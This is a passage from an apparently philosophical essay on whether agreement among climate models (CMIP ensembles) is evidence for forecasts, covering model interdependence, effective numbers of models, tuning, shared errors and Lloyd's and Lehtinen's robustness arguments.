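The models agree on both ranges in both cases. Yet estimates near 3°C favour the narrow range over the wide one, and estimates just below 4.5°C do the opposite. Whoever records only that the models agreed has thrown away the information that matters. (The wide range is always at least as probable as the narrow one, because it contains it. What can change is how much of its probability the narrow range accounts for.)

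All 17 of Parker's models put warming by 2050 between 1 and 2°C, so they also agree that it will be between 0.5 and 2.5°C, and that it will be above 0.8°C. Dethier's argument about exclusive hypotheses would apply if someone had proposed the range of 1 to 2°C beforehand and asked whether it was right. But scientists usually choose a range after seeing the output, and they want to know where its limits should be.

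In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC judged an ECS between 1.5 and 4.5°C likely, below 1°C extremely unlikely and above 6°C very unlikely. It had lowered the bottom of the likely range from 2°C in the previous report. The IPCC did not use agreement among models to choose between these overlapping ranges. The models' values ran from 2.1 to 4.7°C, so at least one was above the likely range.

Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number seem to be a counterexample, since their agreement was strong evidence. Dethier attributes this to Perrin knowing roughly how large the error in each experiment could be. Suppose three methods give 2.5, 3.0 and 3.3 for some quantity, and each is accurate to within 1. The true value must then lie between 2.3 and 3.5, because only values in that range are within 1 of all three results. Scientists do not have margins of error like these for climate models, or at least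 not ones small enough to answer the questions they care about.

The public often asks questions with mutually exclusive answers, such as whether people are warming the planet and whether climate change is making hurricanes stronger. Agreement among models may help answer these questions, even if climate scientists consider some of them settled.

If the models are the problem, as Parker suggests, better analysis of their output may not help much. If the problem is counting how many models agree, statistical methods that use the whole spread of results may do better, but this is still disputed. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav defends the arguments against expressing uncertainty about the climate as probabilities, and says they still hold against recently improved probabilistic methods. On the alternative view, an ensemble that projects 1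 to 2°C of warming shows only that scientists can't rule out warming in that range. It doesn't show how likely that warming is, or that more is impossible.

### Can the pattern of agreement show how reliable the models are?

The arguments so far begin with a single unanimous forecast and need an independent reason to trust the models. In 2024 Parker proposed using agreement over many questions to learn how reliable the models are. Models that are right only 60% of the time and err independently would hardly ever be unanimous. If they are unanimous repeatedly, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

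Parker considers a group of similar yes-or-no questions, such as whether average summer rainfall will increase or decrease at each of many places in the middle latitudes. Let r be the share of these questions that a typical model answers correctly. There are three hypotheses about r:

- High: r is far above 50%, so the models are nearly always right.
- Middling: r is neither far above nor far below 50%.
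- Low: r is far below 50%, so the models are nearly always wrong.

Models mostly agree when they are either highly reliable or very unreliable, because they give the same right answers or the same wrong ones. Models of middling reliability should often split. If narrow majorities are the norm, scientists should conclude that the models are middling and place little trust in the majority. If near-unanimity is the norm, they can rule out middling reliability, but they still have to decide whether the models are highly reliable or very unreliable.

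This reasoning assumes that most of the models are about equally reliable on the questions in the group, and that the effective number of models (the number of fully independent models that would carry as much information as the ensemble) is at least about six. Without the second assumption, an ensemble of near-copies could be unanimous on every question but right only half the time.

The method can be illustrated with six independent models and three possible values of r: 95% (high), 50% (middling) and 5% (low). Parker's own illustration starts with probabilities of 48% for the high hypothesis and 1% for the low one, which leaves 51% for the middling one.

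| Reliability | Chance that all six models agree on a question | Starting probability | After one unanimous answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 74% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Middling | 3% | 51% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Low | 74% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Two unanimous answers almost eliminate the middling hypothesis. Nearly all of its probability goes to the high hypothesis, because that one started 48 times as probable as the low one. Further agreement cannot change this ratio. If the high hypothesis had started at 30% and the low one at 20%, no amount of agreement could have raised the high one above 60%. Scientists therefore need some other reason to think the models aren't systematically wrong.

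Dethier thinks models usually have a better than even chance of being right, since a model would have to be seriously defective to do worse than a coin toss. Parker is less sure, because a small error can make a model wrong when the true value is close to the line between yes and no. If rainfall in some region will really increase by 1% and the models share an error of 2 percentage points in the dry direction, nearly all of them will predict a decrease. A model could be very good by most standards and still fail on every question of this kind. The IPCC's test of whether a change exceeds natural variability creates another such line, and it isn't always easy to tell in advance which changes will fall close to it.

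Parker also doubts that scientists will often be able to use the method. They have to decide which questions belong in the same group, and there is no obvious way to do this. Models might be reliable about summer rainfall over northern Europe but unreliable about it over the Mediterranean. If an ensemble is nearly unanimous on some questions and almost evenly split on the rest, with little in between, that suggests the group mixes two types of question. Results from neighbouring places also tend to be correlated, so a hundred unanimous grid points may amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests.

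It is also unclear how often CMIP models meet the two assumptions. The effective number of models is often much smaller than the number in the ensemble. Scientists can't tell from the agreement itself whether the effective number is large enough, because dependent models can also all agree, so they have to measure it some other way. Finally, CMIP models tend to agree strongly on questions that scientists could already answer confidently before the latest models ran, such as whether most places will get warmer if emissions stay high.

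## How independent are climate models of one another?

Parker's method of learning about reliability from patterns of agreement requires an ensemble equivalent to at least about six independent models. CMIP ensembles contain several times that many models, but many of them are closely related. Climate scientists have studied these relationships by comparing the models' errors and by tracing which models contain code from others.

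### Models make similar mistakes

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 CMIP3 models with observations from 1979 to 1999. They examined 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and winds, in each season. For each model they mapped the error, the simulated value minus the observed one, at every point on the grid. They divided each error by the observed variability at that point so that the very wet tropics would not dominate the rainfall maps. Then they checked whether the maps from different models had the same pattern.

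The 24 climate models that Pennell and Reichler studied largely shared the same errors. Pennell and Reichler averaged the models' error maps and measured how closely each model's map matched the average. A correlation of 1 means that two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. For rainfall from December to February, the correlations ran from 0.52 to 0.81. If the models had made unrelated errors of equal size, each would have correlated with the average at only about 0.2, and only because its own errors were part of that average. The average correlation between two models' errors was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity, with some of the highest values for rainfall, cloud cover and surface temperature.

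Pennell and Reichler then subtracted the common error from every map to see which models still looked alike. Nine pairs stood out, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. Some of these connections are hard to guess from the names. The German model ECHAM5 and the Italian model INGV use the same atmospheric model, and Norway's BCM2.0 shares its atmosphere component with France's CNRM-CM3. Treating these four models as four independent sources of evidence about clouds would count each of the two shared atmospheric models twice.

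Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, found the same kind of resemblance in control simulations, without looking at errors. They compared how temperature or rainfall varied over space and time, and grouped the most similar models. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models with versions of the same atmosphere component.

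Similarity between closely related models accounts for only a small part of the dependence. When Pennell and Reichler removed one model from each of six closely related pairs, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. Most of the similarity was spread across the whole ensemble, including models with no obvious connection to one another.

### The family tree

The earliest working GCMs date from the mid-1950s. Their builders apparently worked more or less independently, although they all started from the same simplified equations for the motion of the air. Pirtle and colleagues recount that new groups then commonly began with a version of an existing group's model, and that students and junior researchers from the original centres founded some of these groups. By the 1980s almost nobody wrote a GCM from scratch, because it took too long and cost too much.

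*Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) concluded that most CMIP5 models were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. This makes agreement between generations of models weaker evidence. CMIP5 gave much the same global warming as CMIP3, perhaps partly because it contained newer versions of many of the same models.

The most complete family tree comes from Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*. They used publications and the centres' own documentation to trace the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They concentrated on the atmosphere, and especially on its parameterisations, because clouds cause most of the disagreement about ECS. The models came from 38 institutes or groups of institutes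 in 15 countries, but they belonged to only 14 families, each descended from one early model. (The 2023 version of Kuma, Bender and Jönsson's paper gives 12 main families.)

The families differ greatly in size. One descends from the Community Climate Model of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and has 28 models in CMIP. Another descends from the European weather centre's forecasting model and has 23. These two families share an ancestor, but Kuma and colleagues separated them because they split in the 1980s and have both since become large and diverse. A combined family would have included 51 of the 114 models.

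A family's size depends partly on who may use its code. The American code is public, and a consortium licenses the European code widely, so many centres have built on them. Other centres keep their code private, so their families stay small. A family can therefore contribute many models without being more accurate than the rest. The three largest families supplied 50% of the submitted versions in CMIP3, 52% in CMIP5 and about 70% in CMIP6.

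Some models that share an ancestor warm by similar amounts, but decades of separate development can remove much of this similarity. In CMIP6, all six models descended from the UK's Hadley Centre atmosphere model had a higher climate sensitivity than the average, and all five descended from a model built at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a lower one. In the two largest families, sensitivities were spread fairly evenly above and below the average, though even these families had some characteristic responses, for example in their clouds.

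### How many models is an ensemble worth?

Suppose n models estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same typical size, and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. If each model's error has variance σ², the error of their average has variance

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of N fully independent models would have an error with variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

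N = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For 40 models with an average correlation of 0.1, N is 40/4.9, or about 8. As n grows, N approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.1, N can never exceed 10.

| Actual number of models | Effective number if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

This ceiling resembles the limit on how much unanimous reports can support a conclusion when they might share an error. But ρ measures how closely the models' numerical errors move together, so a ρ of 0.1 does not mean a 10% chance that all the models are wrong.

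The formula weights every model equally and treats all the errors as about the same size. Under those conditions, the average correlation can be used as if it applied to every pair. A few pairs of near-copies in an otherwise diverse ensemble may therefore give the same result as weak similarity among all the models, although the two problems would need different remedies. The correlation must also be calculated for the quantity in question, because errors in today's rainfall may be closely related when errors in projected warming are not, or the other way round. Pennell and Reichler note that several studies found little connection between how well a model simulates the average climate and how well it simulates trends.

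Their own estimates used other methods. One measures how many distinct patterns the error maps contain, and correlation lowers its result less than it lowers the result of the formula for averages. If every pair among 24 models had a correlation of 0.5, this method would give 3.6 effective models and the formula for averages would give 1.9. An effective number therefore means little without an explanation of what it counts.

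After subtracting the error the models shared, Pennell and Reichler estimated the number of effective models among the 24 at 7.5 with one method and about 9 with another. The estimate ranged from about 3 to about 15 depending on the quantity. It was lower for smooth fields, such as temperature high in the atmosphere, and higher for patchy ones, such as rainfall. Another model of the same kind would have added only 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent. When they left the shared error in, the first method gave only three to four effective models.

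Whether this ensemble meets Parker's requirement of about six therefore depends on how one treats the error that all the models share. The higher figures measure how varied the models are after that error is removed. They cannot show that the shared error is small, and its size matters most in deciding whether a unanimous forecast is true.

*On the meaning of independence in climate science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) shows what would follow if the CMIP3 ensemble contained eight independent estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), each equally likely to be too high or too low. The chance that all eight would fall on the same side of the true value would be 2/2⁸, or 1 in 128, so the models' full range, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would contain the true value with a probability of about 99%. Annan and Hargreaves find this much too confident, given the limitations that all the models share, and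 they doubt that the calculations behind such effective numbers of models have a sound basis. If the ensemble were worth only four independent estimates, the chance that the true value lay outside the range would be 1 in 8. Even that figure assumes that each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, which would be false if all the models omitted something that biased them in the same direction.

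Annan and Hargreaves recommend specifying what independence is relative to. Suppose a researcher has the unlabelled output of many models and must guess which one came from MIROC, a Japanese model. The researcher is then shown the output of MRI, another Japanese model with some of the same origins. If the researcher now favours outputs that look like MRI's, they regard the two models as dependent. If the guess stays the same, the models are independent given the ensemble. This definition is clear, and Annan and Hargreaves expect most pairs of models without an institutional or historical link to meet it. But two models can be independent in this sense and still share the ensemble's overall error. The argument from agreement works only if the models' errors are independent given the truth about the climate, and the error maps are correlated, which shows that they are not.

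Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, say it is effectively impossible at present to measure the correlation between the models' forecasting errors. They treat the models' projections as equally correlated samples from the range of possible future climates, and show that the estimated variance has to be divided by 1 − r, where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 doubles the variance, and 0.75 quadruples it, which makes the uncertainty range twice as wide. They admit that they have no real idea what the correlation should be, and that it might be as high as 0.99, which would make the range ten times as wide.

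Jewson and Hawkins also describe how to find out. Modellers would tune each model only on data up to 1980, run it forward to 2010, and compare the forecast with what happened. They would repeat this with data up to 1985, 1990 and so on. This would provide only four tests of forecasts 15 years ahead, and forecasts for 2100 extend much further.

### Which kinds of sharing are harmless?

A correlation between models does not show why they are similar. Models can resemble one another because they share code or theory, or because modellers have the same gaps in knowledge or tuned them to the same observations. These causes overlap, since code usually implements a theory, but they differ in how they affect the strength of agreement as evidence.

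Shared theory is least worrying when it has passed thorough tests outside climate modelling. Every GCM assumes that energy is conserved and that air obeys the laws of fluid motion. These principles belong to the shared core in Levins's argument. A model that dropped them for variety would be worse, and its agreement with the others would add no evidence. Even a false shared assumption can be harmless. For example, treating air as a continuous substance makes no practical difference to winds across a box 100 km wide.

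If two modelling centres use the same program to calculate how radiation passes through clear air, and physicists have checked it against much more detailed calculations, sharing it does little to weaken the models' agreement as evidence. But if they use the same formula for when a cloud starts to rain, and nobody knows whether it holds in a warmer world, the second model provides almost no check on the first model's treatment of rain. Rewriting the formula in another programming language would protect against typing mistakes, but both models would still share any error in the formula itself.

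Shared gaps in knowledge are harder to deal with because comparing the models' code does not reveal them. Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, point out that all modellers rely on the same limited understanding of the Earth and face similar technological limits. Two teams that never spoke to each other could therefore omit the same process because nobody had discovered it or no computer was fast enough to include it, and a family tree of models would still show theirs as unrelated.

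Tuning can also make unrelated models agree. Modellers often adjust the clouds in their models to balance the energy at the top of the atmosphere. Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part four* (2014) quotes a modelling paper that describes this as "adjusting a deficient representation of clouds", not necessarily to improve it. For example, one model might reflect the right amount of sunlight with too few clouds that are too bright, and another with too many clouds that are too dim. Both would match satellite measurements of reflected sunlight, but their agreement is no evidence that either represents clouds correctly. If warming reduces cloud cover, each cloud lost will reduce reflected sunlight more in the first model than in the second.

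Science of Doom gives another example of models matching well on one measure but not on another. The models reproduce twentieth-century warming fairly well when each is compared with its own starting point, but a graph of their actual temperatures shows a much poorer match.

Tuning does not weaken a claim if the result would be the same without it. Most groups say they do not tune for ECS directly, but indirect effects are harder to rule out. Pirtle and colleagues quote the climate scientists Claudia Tebaldi and Reto Knutti, who observed that once modellers are satisfied with a model, they rarely check whether other parameter values would fit the past equally well but predict a different future. If every centre stops at its first satisfactory version, the ensemble will probably cover only part of the range of plausible answers.

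### When the models agreed and the observations did not

Most GCMs agree on a false pattern of rainfall in the tropical Pacific. Over the real central and eastern Pacific, the main belt of heavy rain lies north of the equator for most of the year. A second belt, in the southwest, slants away from the equator towards the southeast. Most GCMs extend this second belt too far east and make it too strong there, which produces two parallel belts, one on each side of the equator. Modellers have known about this error since the 1990s, and it remains in the averages of CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6, though some models do much better than others.

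Satellites and rain gauges show that the extra rain belt in the models does not exist. Without those observations, a scientist who counted models would have found that a large majority, from many countries and over several generations, simulated it. The causes are still uncertain, but researchers suspect the parameterisation of rising moist air, an equatorial ocean surface that is too cold in the models, and errors in distant clouds that affect the balance of heat between the hemispheres. Centres with different code have made related approximations in all these areas. Chance is a poor explanation, because natural variability would not keep producing the same error in the same place for this long.

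Recent ocean temperatures are a less clear case. From about 1980 to 2020, the surface of the eastern equatorial Pacific warmed very little, and parts of it cooled, while the western Pacific warmed. Much of the Southern Ocean around Antarctica also cooled. Most models simulated warming in both regions, and typically at least as much warming in the eastern Pacific as in the western. Few simulations come close to the observed pattern.

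Some researchers attribute the mismatch mainly to natural variability. The real Pacific swings between warmer and cooler states over decades. Averaging many simulations removes these swings, but observations record only one history and still contain them. If an unusual swing hid the effect of greenhouse gases, the models could be right about that effect, and the eastern Pacific should eventually catch up. Other researchers attribute the mismatch to errors in the models. They note that the models are too cold along the equator, which may distort how the simulated ocean there responds to warming, and that most CMIP models leave out meltwater from the Antarctic ice sheet, which can cool the Southern Ocean's surface. Changes in ozone and airborne particles may also have contributed. Both explanations may be partly right, and researchers still dispute how much each contributes.

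Adding more models of the present kind will not easily settle whether the observed pattern is a natural swing, because scientists judge this largely by how much the models' own climates vary. The models might share an error in that variability. If they all make decadal swings in the Pacific too weak, the observed trend will look too unusual to be natural. If they make the swings too strong, the trend could pass as natural even though the models get the response to greenhouse gases wrong.

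Neither case contradicts the core claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, since the global average temperature has risen roughly as the models simulated. But both concern regional detail, which people often want from a projection. They give scientists reason to assume that models are more likely to share errors about regional rainfall and patterns of ocean warming than about the direction of global temperature change.

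### Can scientists correct for dependence?

The simplest correction is to give similar models less weight. Suppose one family has eight models with an ECS of 4°C, and another has two with an ECS of 3°C. Weighting every model equally gives an average ECS of 3.8°C, but weighting each family equally gives 3.5°C. Kuma and colleagues used a more refined version that gives each of the oldest ancestors the same weight and divides that weight step by step among its descendants.

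Average climate sensitivity was 0.47°C higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5 when all submitted versions counted equally, but only 0.06°C higher when the models were weighted based on their code. Part of the apparent rise between generations may therefore reflect the number of closely related, highly sensitive models in CMIP6. But the weighting widened the gap between generations in how much extra heat doubled carbon dioxide traps and in how strongly the planet sheds heat as it warms. These two differences affect climate sensitivity in opposite directions, so the weighted averages are close partly because the differences offset each other.

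The effect of weighting also depends on which unit receives equal weight. Giving each institute or each country the same total weight increased the differences between CMIP5 and CMIP6 in the main climate feedbacks. Both units are imperfect guides to model similarity, because one institute can build two quite different models and institutes on different continents can run versions of the same model.

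Weights can instead depend on how similar the models' outputs are, which avoids having to investigate their code. But models may produce similar outputs because they are all accurate, and this method would penalise them for it. Output is also an unreliable guide to ancestry. Kuma and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built models of water flow from known parts, and so knew how the models were related, but could not fully recover those relationships from the output. Code-based weights can also penalise good choices, since a centre may adopt another centre's cloud formula because it is the best one available, and both models then lose weight. Neither method can remove an error that every model shares, because a weighted average of answers that are all too low is also too low.

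Scientists can also discard models and keep a smaller set. This is safe enough for exact duplicates, but choosing among the rest is difficult. Pirtle and colleagues compare a study of the South Asian monsoon with one of Arctic sea ice. Each study kept the six models that best reproduced the past behaviour of its subject, and only one model was in both sets. The models within each set may well have succeeded for the same reason, so anyone citing their later agreement would need to argue separately that they are independent. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, found no evidence that any subset predicted significantly better than the full ensemble. Sansom and colleagues cite work showing that weighting models by a mistaken estimate of their skill can be worse than weighting them equally.

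Even a more elaborate correction may change little. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (Huang, Hammerling and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical method that estimates the models' biases and the dependence between models. Compared with the simple average, the method lowered the projected temperature for 2070–2100 by about 0.8°C in central North America and raised it by about 0.5°C in East Asia. Both corrections were far smaller than the remaining uncertainty, with 90% ranges 3 to 6°C wide.

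A designed ensemble would deal with the problem earlier, because modelling centres could agree in advance to cover the plausible treatments of clouds, ocean mixing and other uncertain processes. They already do something like this for the parameter values in a single model, using perturbed-parameter ensembles. Doing it for the structure of models is much harder, because nobody has a list of all the possible cloud formulas, and building and testing a working GCM around each one would take years. Annan and Hargreaves note that the field does not yet have well-developed methods, or even settled terminology, for such a design. A designed ensemble would also be limited to the alternatives that someone had thought of.

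Statisticians mostly have to use judgment to decide how much to widen the range for errors common to all models. Sansom and colleagues multiply the ensemble's spread by a factor, κ, of at least 1, where 1 means treating the real Earth as just another model. They explain that estimating the shared error from data would take an extremely long series of observations, because that error probably changes slowly. Huang and colleagues used a similar factor and set it to 1 because they did not know how inadequate the models were.

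## Can agreement support a cause rather than a forecast?

The more structure climate models share, the less their agreement supports a forecast. But the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd has argued since 2009 that some of this shared structure is useful for judging how far the models' successes support the claim that greenhouse gases caused the warming so far.

An explanation can be correct without being much use for forecasting. Lloyd's example is the measles virus, which explains every case of the disease, but exposure to it is a poor predictor of who will fall ill, at least where most people are immune. Likewise, a climate model might correctly represent the main cause of global warming and still be wrong about rainfall in 2050.

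### A shared core in different surroundings

Lloyd uses the term causal core for the cause-and-effect structure common to all models of one type. In greenhouse models, the core is the set of equations for how gases absorb and emit heat radiation. Modelling centres write these equations in different ways, and each centre combines them with its own treatment of clouds, ocean mixing and other processes. The models need these other parts too, and without the cloud formulas, for example, the simulated atmosphere would break down.

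Her argument, which she calls model robustness, has four conditions:

- The models share a causal core but differ in their other assumptions.
- Evidence from outside the models supports the core.
- Some evidence supports each of the differing assumptions, even if nobody knows which is best.
- The models all give the same result, and observations confirm it.

If these conditions hold, scientists should become more confident that the core helps cause the result. They can then be more confident in other results that depend on the same core. A forecast for 2050 can gain support only indirectly, as one of these other results.

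Evidence can support two incompatible cloud formulas because observations of clouds are incomplete. One formula may fit measurements of moisture while another fits measurements of droplet size. Lloyd (2010), in *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models*, describes research groups that use such data to build small-scale models of individual clouds, then use those models to improve the formulas in GCMs. She also cites a US programme of heavily instrumented sites on land and at sea. Data from these sites and from satellites confirmed that the models' values for water vapour were in the right range.

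### Fourteen models and one century

Lloyd's main example comes from the IPCC's 2007 report. Fourteen GCMs produced 58 simulations of the twentieth century that included both human influences, such as greenhouse gases and particle pollution, and natural ones, such as volcanic eruptions. The models used different formulas for clouds, and some included influences that others left out, such as changes in land use. The average of the simulations warmed by about 0.8°C over the century and stayed close to the observed record.

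The IPCC also showed 19 simulations from five models with natural causes only. They included the physics of greenhouse gases but not the rise in their concentrations. These simulations agreed with one another too, but they were too cool in the late twentieth century. Agreement therefore could not show which set was right, and both had to be compared with the thermometer record.

A match with the record can also come from errors that cancel out. Suppose one model warms by 0.5°C for each unit of extra heating and receives 1.6 units. Another warms by 1°C per unit but receives only 0.8 units, because its particle pollution reflects more sunlight. Both warm by 0.8°C, although one is twice as sensitive as the other. In 2007, the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with very different sensitivities matched twentieth-century warming partly because the more sensitive ones tended to have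 less net heating. The match is therefore better evidence that greenhouse gases cause warming than of how much they cause.

Modellers may also have adjusted their models to fit the temperature record. Lloyd therefore gives weight to a test that used the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. In 2003 Ben Santer and colleagues simulated how this height had changed. Their results matched the observations when they included human causes but not when they used natural causes alone. Such adjustments cannot easily explain the match, because modellers did not use changes in tropopause height to develop the models.

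### Is each model a new piece of evidence?

Lloyd supports her argument with a proof by the philosopher Branden Fitelson that two independent pieces of evidence for a hypothesis support it more strongly together than either does alone. A single climate model could gain support in this way by passing one test against ocean temperatures and another against air pressure.

Lloyd extends the idea from several tests of one model to several models. Each model is like an experiment that tests the same core with different assumptions around it, so success in many models is varied evidence for the core. But fourteen models that match the same temperature record have passed only one observational test. A second model's success adds support only to the extent that it could have failed after the first had succeeded. If the two models share most of their code, or if both centres tuned their models to the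 record, the second was unlikely to fail.

Lloyd argues that any variety in the models' assumptions provides some confirmation, and she treats the models as if scientists had chosen them at random. Ensembles of opportunity are not random samples, so this part of her argument is weak. Even if each new model adds some support, it may add very little.

### What supports the core itself?

The evidence for the greenhouse core began with laboratory measurements. In the mid-nineteenth century the physicist John Tyndall passed heat radiation through tubes of different gases and measured how much came out. Oxygen and nitrogen, which make up most of the air, absorbed almost none, while water vapour and carbon dioxide absorbed much more. Physicists now use laboratory spectroscopy to measure absorption separately at each wavelength. Carbon dioxide absorbs strongly at around 15 micrometres, where the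 Earth gives off a lot of heat. Modellers base their radiation calculations on measurements like these, which would remain valid even if every GCM turned out to be useless.

But a tube of gas has no clouds, oceans or winds. Lloyd notes that after Tyndall's experiments people could still doubt whether the laboratory was similar enough to the real atmosphere. Carbon dioxide might absorb heat as measured, but clouds might respond by reflecting enough extra sunlight to cancel the warming. GCMs help with this problem in the way Levins described, by combining the measured absorption with many different treatments of clouds.

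Lloyd's argument requires the models to share the causal core, since a model without it could not test it. She even expects models to represent the core more similarly as they improve. When scientists treat models as separate measurements, like Perrin's methods for finding Avogadro's number, this similarity makes their agreement weaker evidence. But a shared cloud formula is a weakness on either approach.

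### Weisberg's robust theorems

Weisberg had already described how to derive a claim about the common core of a group of models. Modellers first look for a result that all the models produce, and then for the structure that produces it in each one. They then translate that structure from mathematics into a statement about the world. Finally, they investigate when the structure fails to produce the result. This yields a robust theorem of the form "other things being equal, if the core structure is present, the result will occur". The Volterra principle about pesticides is one example.

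Lloyd applies this form to climate. Other things being equal, if greenhouse gases affect the Earth's energy budget in the lawlike way the models represent, more of these gases will raise the global average temperature. As with the Volterra principle, the "if" clause needs evidence from outside the models.

Weisberg holds that comparing models identifies the theorem, and that the theorem's support comes mainly from earlier evidence that the mathematics can represent systems of this kind. Lloyd also counts the success of each model's results and the evidence for its particular assumptions. Weisberg adds that if the models are varied enough, the real phenomenon "very likely" has a causal structure like their shared core. This is plausible for greenhouse warming, where the core has a lot of other support, but would be much less plausible for a core supported only by its presence in many models.

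### Do all the false assumptions have to go?

In 2011 the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued that comparing models is a way to discover hypotheses, not to confirm them. *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2012) replies to two of their arguments.

One argument is that modellers never replace every false assumption in a family of models. A false assumption that all the models share might therefore be producing the result, so nobody can say that the core has captured the real cause. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova cite a model of how forests change over time. Its author checked that a result did not depend on the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but left other false assumptions untested.

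Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that one such check is not enough to make a result credible. But they reject the demand to remove every false assumption, because no model could meet it. By that standard, a model with a slightly inaccurate gravitational constant would not represent gravity at all. They claim only that confidence should increase as modellers show that more doubtful assumptions do not affect the result.

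The other argument is that the assumptions modellers try are rarely independent. Modellers choose them from the same standard set, and may prefer ones that preserve a favourite result. Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that rival researchers have an incentive to show that the result is fragile. They add that two assumptions can have a lot in common and still test a result, as long as they are false in different ways. In economic geography, for example, one model might make transport costs rise in a straight line with distance, while another assumes that a fraction of the goods is lost on the way. Both include the realistic idea that longer journeys cost more. If industries cluster in both models, neither the straight line nor the lost goods are likely to be the reason. Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that this method would fail in a field that never questioned its core assumptions.

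*Robustness Redux* (Odenbaugh 2013) later put the objection as a dilemma for a modeller who replaces a worrying assumption and gets the same result. If the new assumption is true, the modeller could have used it without comparing models. If it is another simplification, the worry remains.

The second half of this dilemma is too pessimistic. Suppose one cloud formula makes clouds cool a warming planet too much, and another makes them cool it too little. Both are false, but if the planet warms with either one, and the amount of warming changes steadily between them, then it would also warm with the true behaviour of clouds, which lies in between. Odenbaugh's worry would remain if both formulas were wrong in the same direction. Such an error could easily change the amount of warming, but it would reverse the core claim only if the formulas missed a cooling effect large enough to cancel all of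 the warming.

### What is left for agreement to do?

If laboratory measurements support the core and thermometers support the result, it may be unclear why anyone needs fourteen models. Lehtinen points out in a recent paper that most of the evidence Lloyd lists would support the core even if only one climate model existed, and says the role of agreement "remains unclear" in Lloyd's account.

Lehtinen (2016) proposed in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness* that agreement can show that a result depends on well-supported assumptions and not on doubtful ones. This matters because evidence for one result of a theory can also support another. For example, the theory of continental drift implies that the rocks of the ocean floor have a striped magnetic pattern, and that the climate of any piece of land has changed as the land moved. Finding the stripes supports the theory, and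 so supports the claim about past climates too. The same reasoning may fail for a climate model, because one set of assumptions could produce the result that scientists have checked while a different set produces the forecast.

Lehtinen's main example is Arctic sea ice. In the models that the IPCC used in 2007, the summer ice melted too slowly. About a quarter of the models in its 2013 report got the extent of the ice right, which the IPCC attributed to better treatments of the atmosphere and the ice. The table simplifies the comparison.

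| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse core | Included | Included |
| Atmosphere and sea-ice components | Old | New |
| Past global warming | Matches observations | Matches observations |
| Arctic summer ice | Melts too slowly | About right |
| Further warming as carbon dioxide rises | Yes | Yes |

With only the earlier model, a critic could suspect that the flaw in its treatment of ice had also produced its forecast of warming. The later model makes this less likely, because it replaces the faulty components and still forecasts warming and matches past temperatures. The forecast and the match therefore probably depend on assumptions that both models share, such as the greenhouse core, so the temperature record is now stronger evidence for the forecast.

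Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the forecast has a 90% chance of being true if it depends only on well-supported assumptions, and a 50% chance if it depends on the old ice component. Scientists think there is a 40% chance that it depends on that component, so their confidence in the forecast is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

They now replace the component, and the forecast stays the same. That result was certain if the forecast did not depend on the old component, but had only a 25% chance if it did. So the probability that the forecast depends on the old component falls from 40% to about 14%, and confidence in the forecast rises from 74% to about 84%. Further replacements could bring confidence close to 90% but no higher, because the remaining assumptions support only 90%. If the new component was bound to repeat the old one's mistake, the forecast would have stayed the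 same whether or not it depended on the component, and confidence would have remained at 74%.

### When agreement adds nothing, or does harm

How much agreement adds depends on what else the modellers know. According to Lehtinen, it adds almost nothing if they were already sure that the assumption they replaced was irrelevant.

Agreement among models can even reduce confidence in a forecast. Suppose modellers had kept the core assumptions, changed nearly everything else, and found that the simulated ice still melted too slowly while the simulated planet still warmed. The core assumptions would then be the most likely source of the error in the ice. The forecast of warming depends on the same assumptions, so the models' agreement would be a reason to trust that forecast less.

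It is also difficult to tell which components are responsible for a model's successes and errors, because the components interact. A new ice component may improve the results because it is more accurate, or because its errors cancel errors in the cloud component. To know for certain, modellers would have to test every combination of components. With two versions of each component, that means 1,024 models for 10 components and more than a million for 20. Lehtinen notes that real climate models contain thousands of assumptions. Scientists can therefore usually test only a small fraction of the combinations, so they can only partly identify which assumptions a result depends on.

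Lehtinen and Lloyd also disagree about the assumptions that vary between models. Lloyd counts the evidence for each model's own cloud formula as part of the support for greenhouse warming. Lehtinen argues that if the models show that warming does not depend on a particular formula, evidence for that formula cannot support the warming. Otherwise, a modeller could add any irrelevant fact to a model and count the evidence for that fact as evidence of warming. Evidence for something all the cloud formulas share could still count, because the warming may depend on it.

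Lehtinen seems right about this, but Lloyd still has good reason to ask for evidence about clouds, because it helps show that the formulas the modellers tried are realistic. If warming occurred only with absurd treatments of clouds, we could learn little about Earth from the models.

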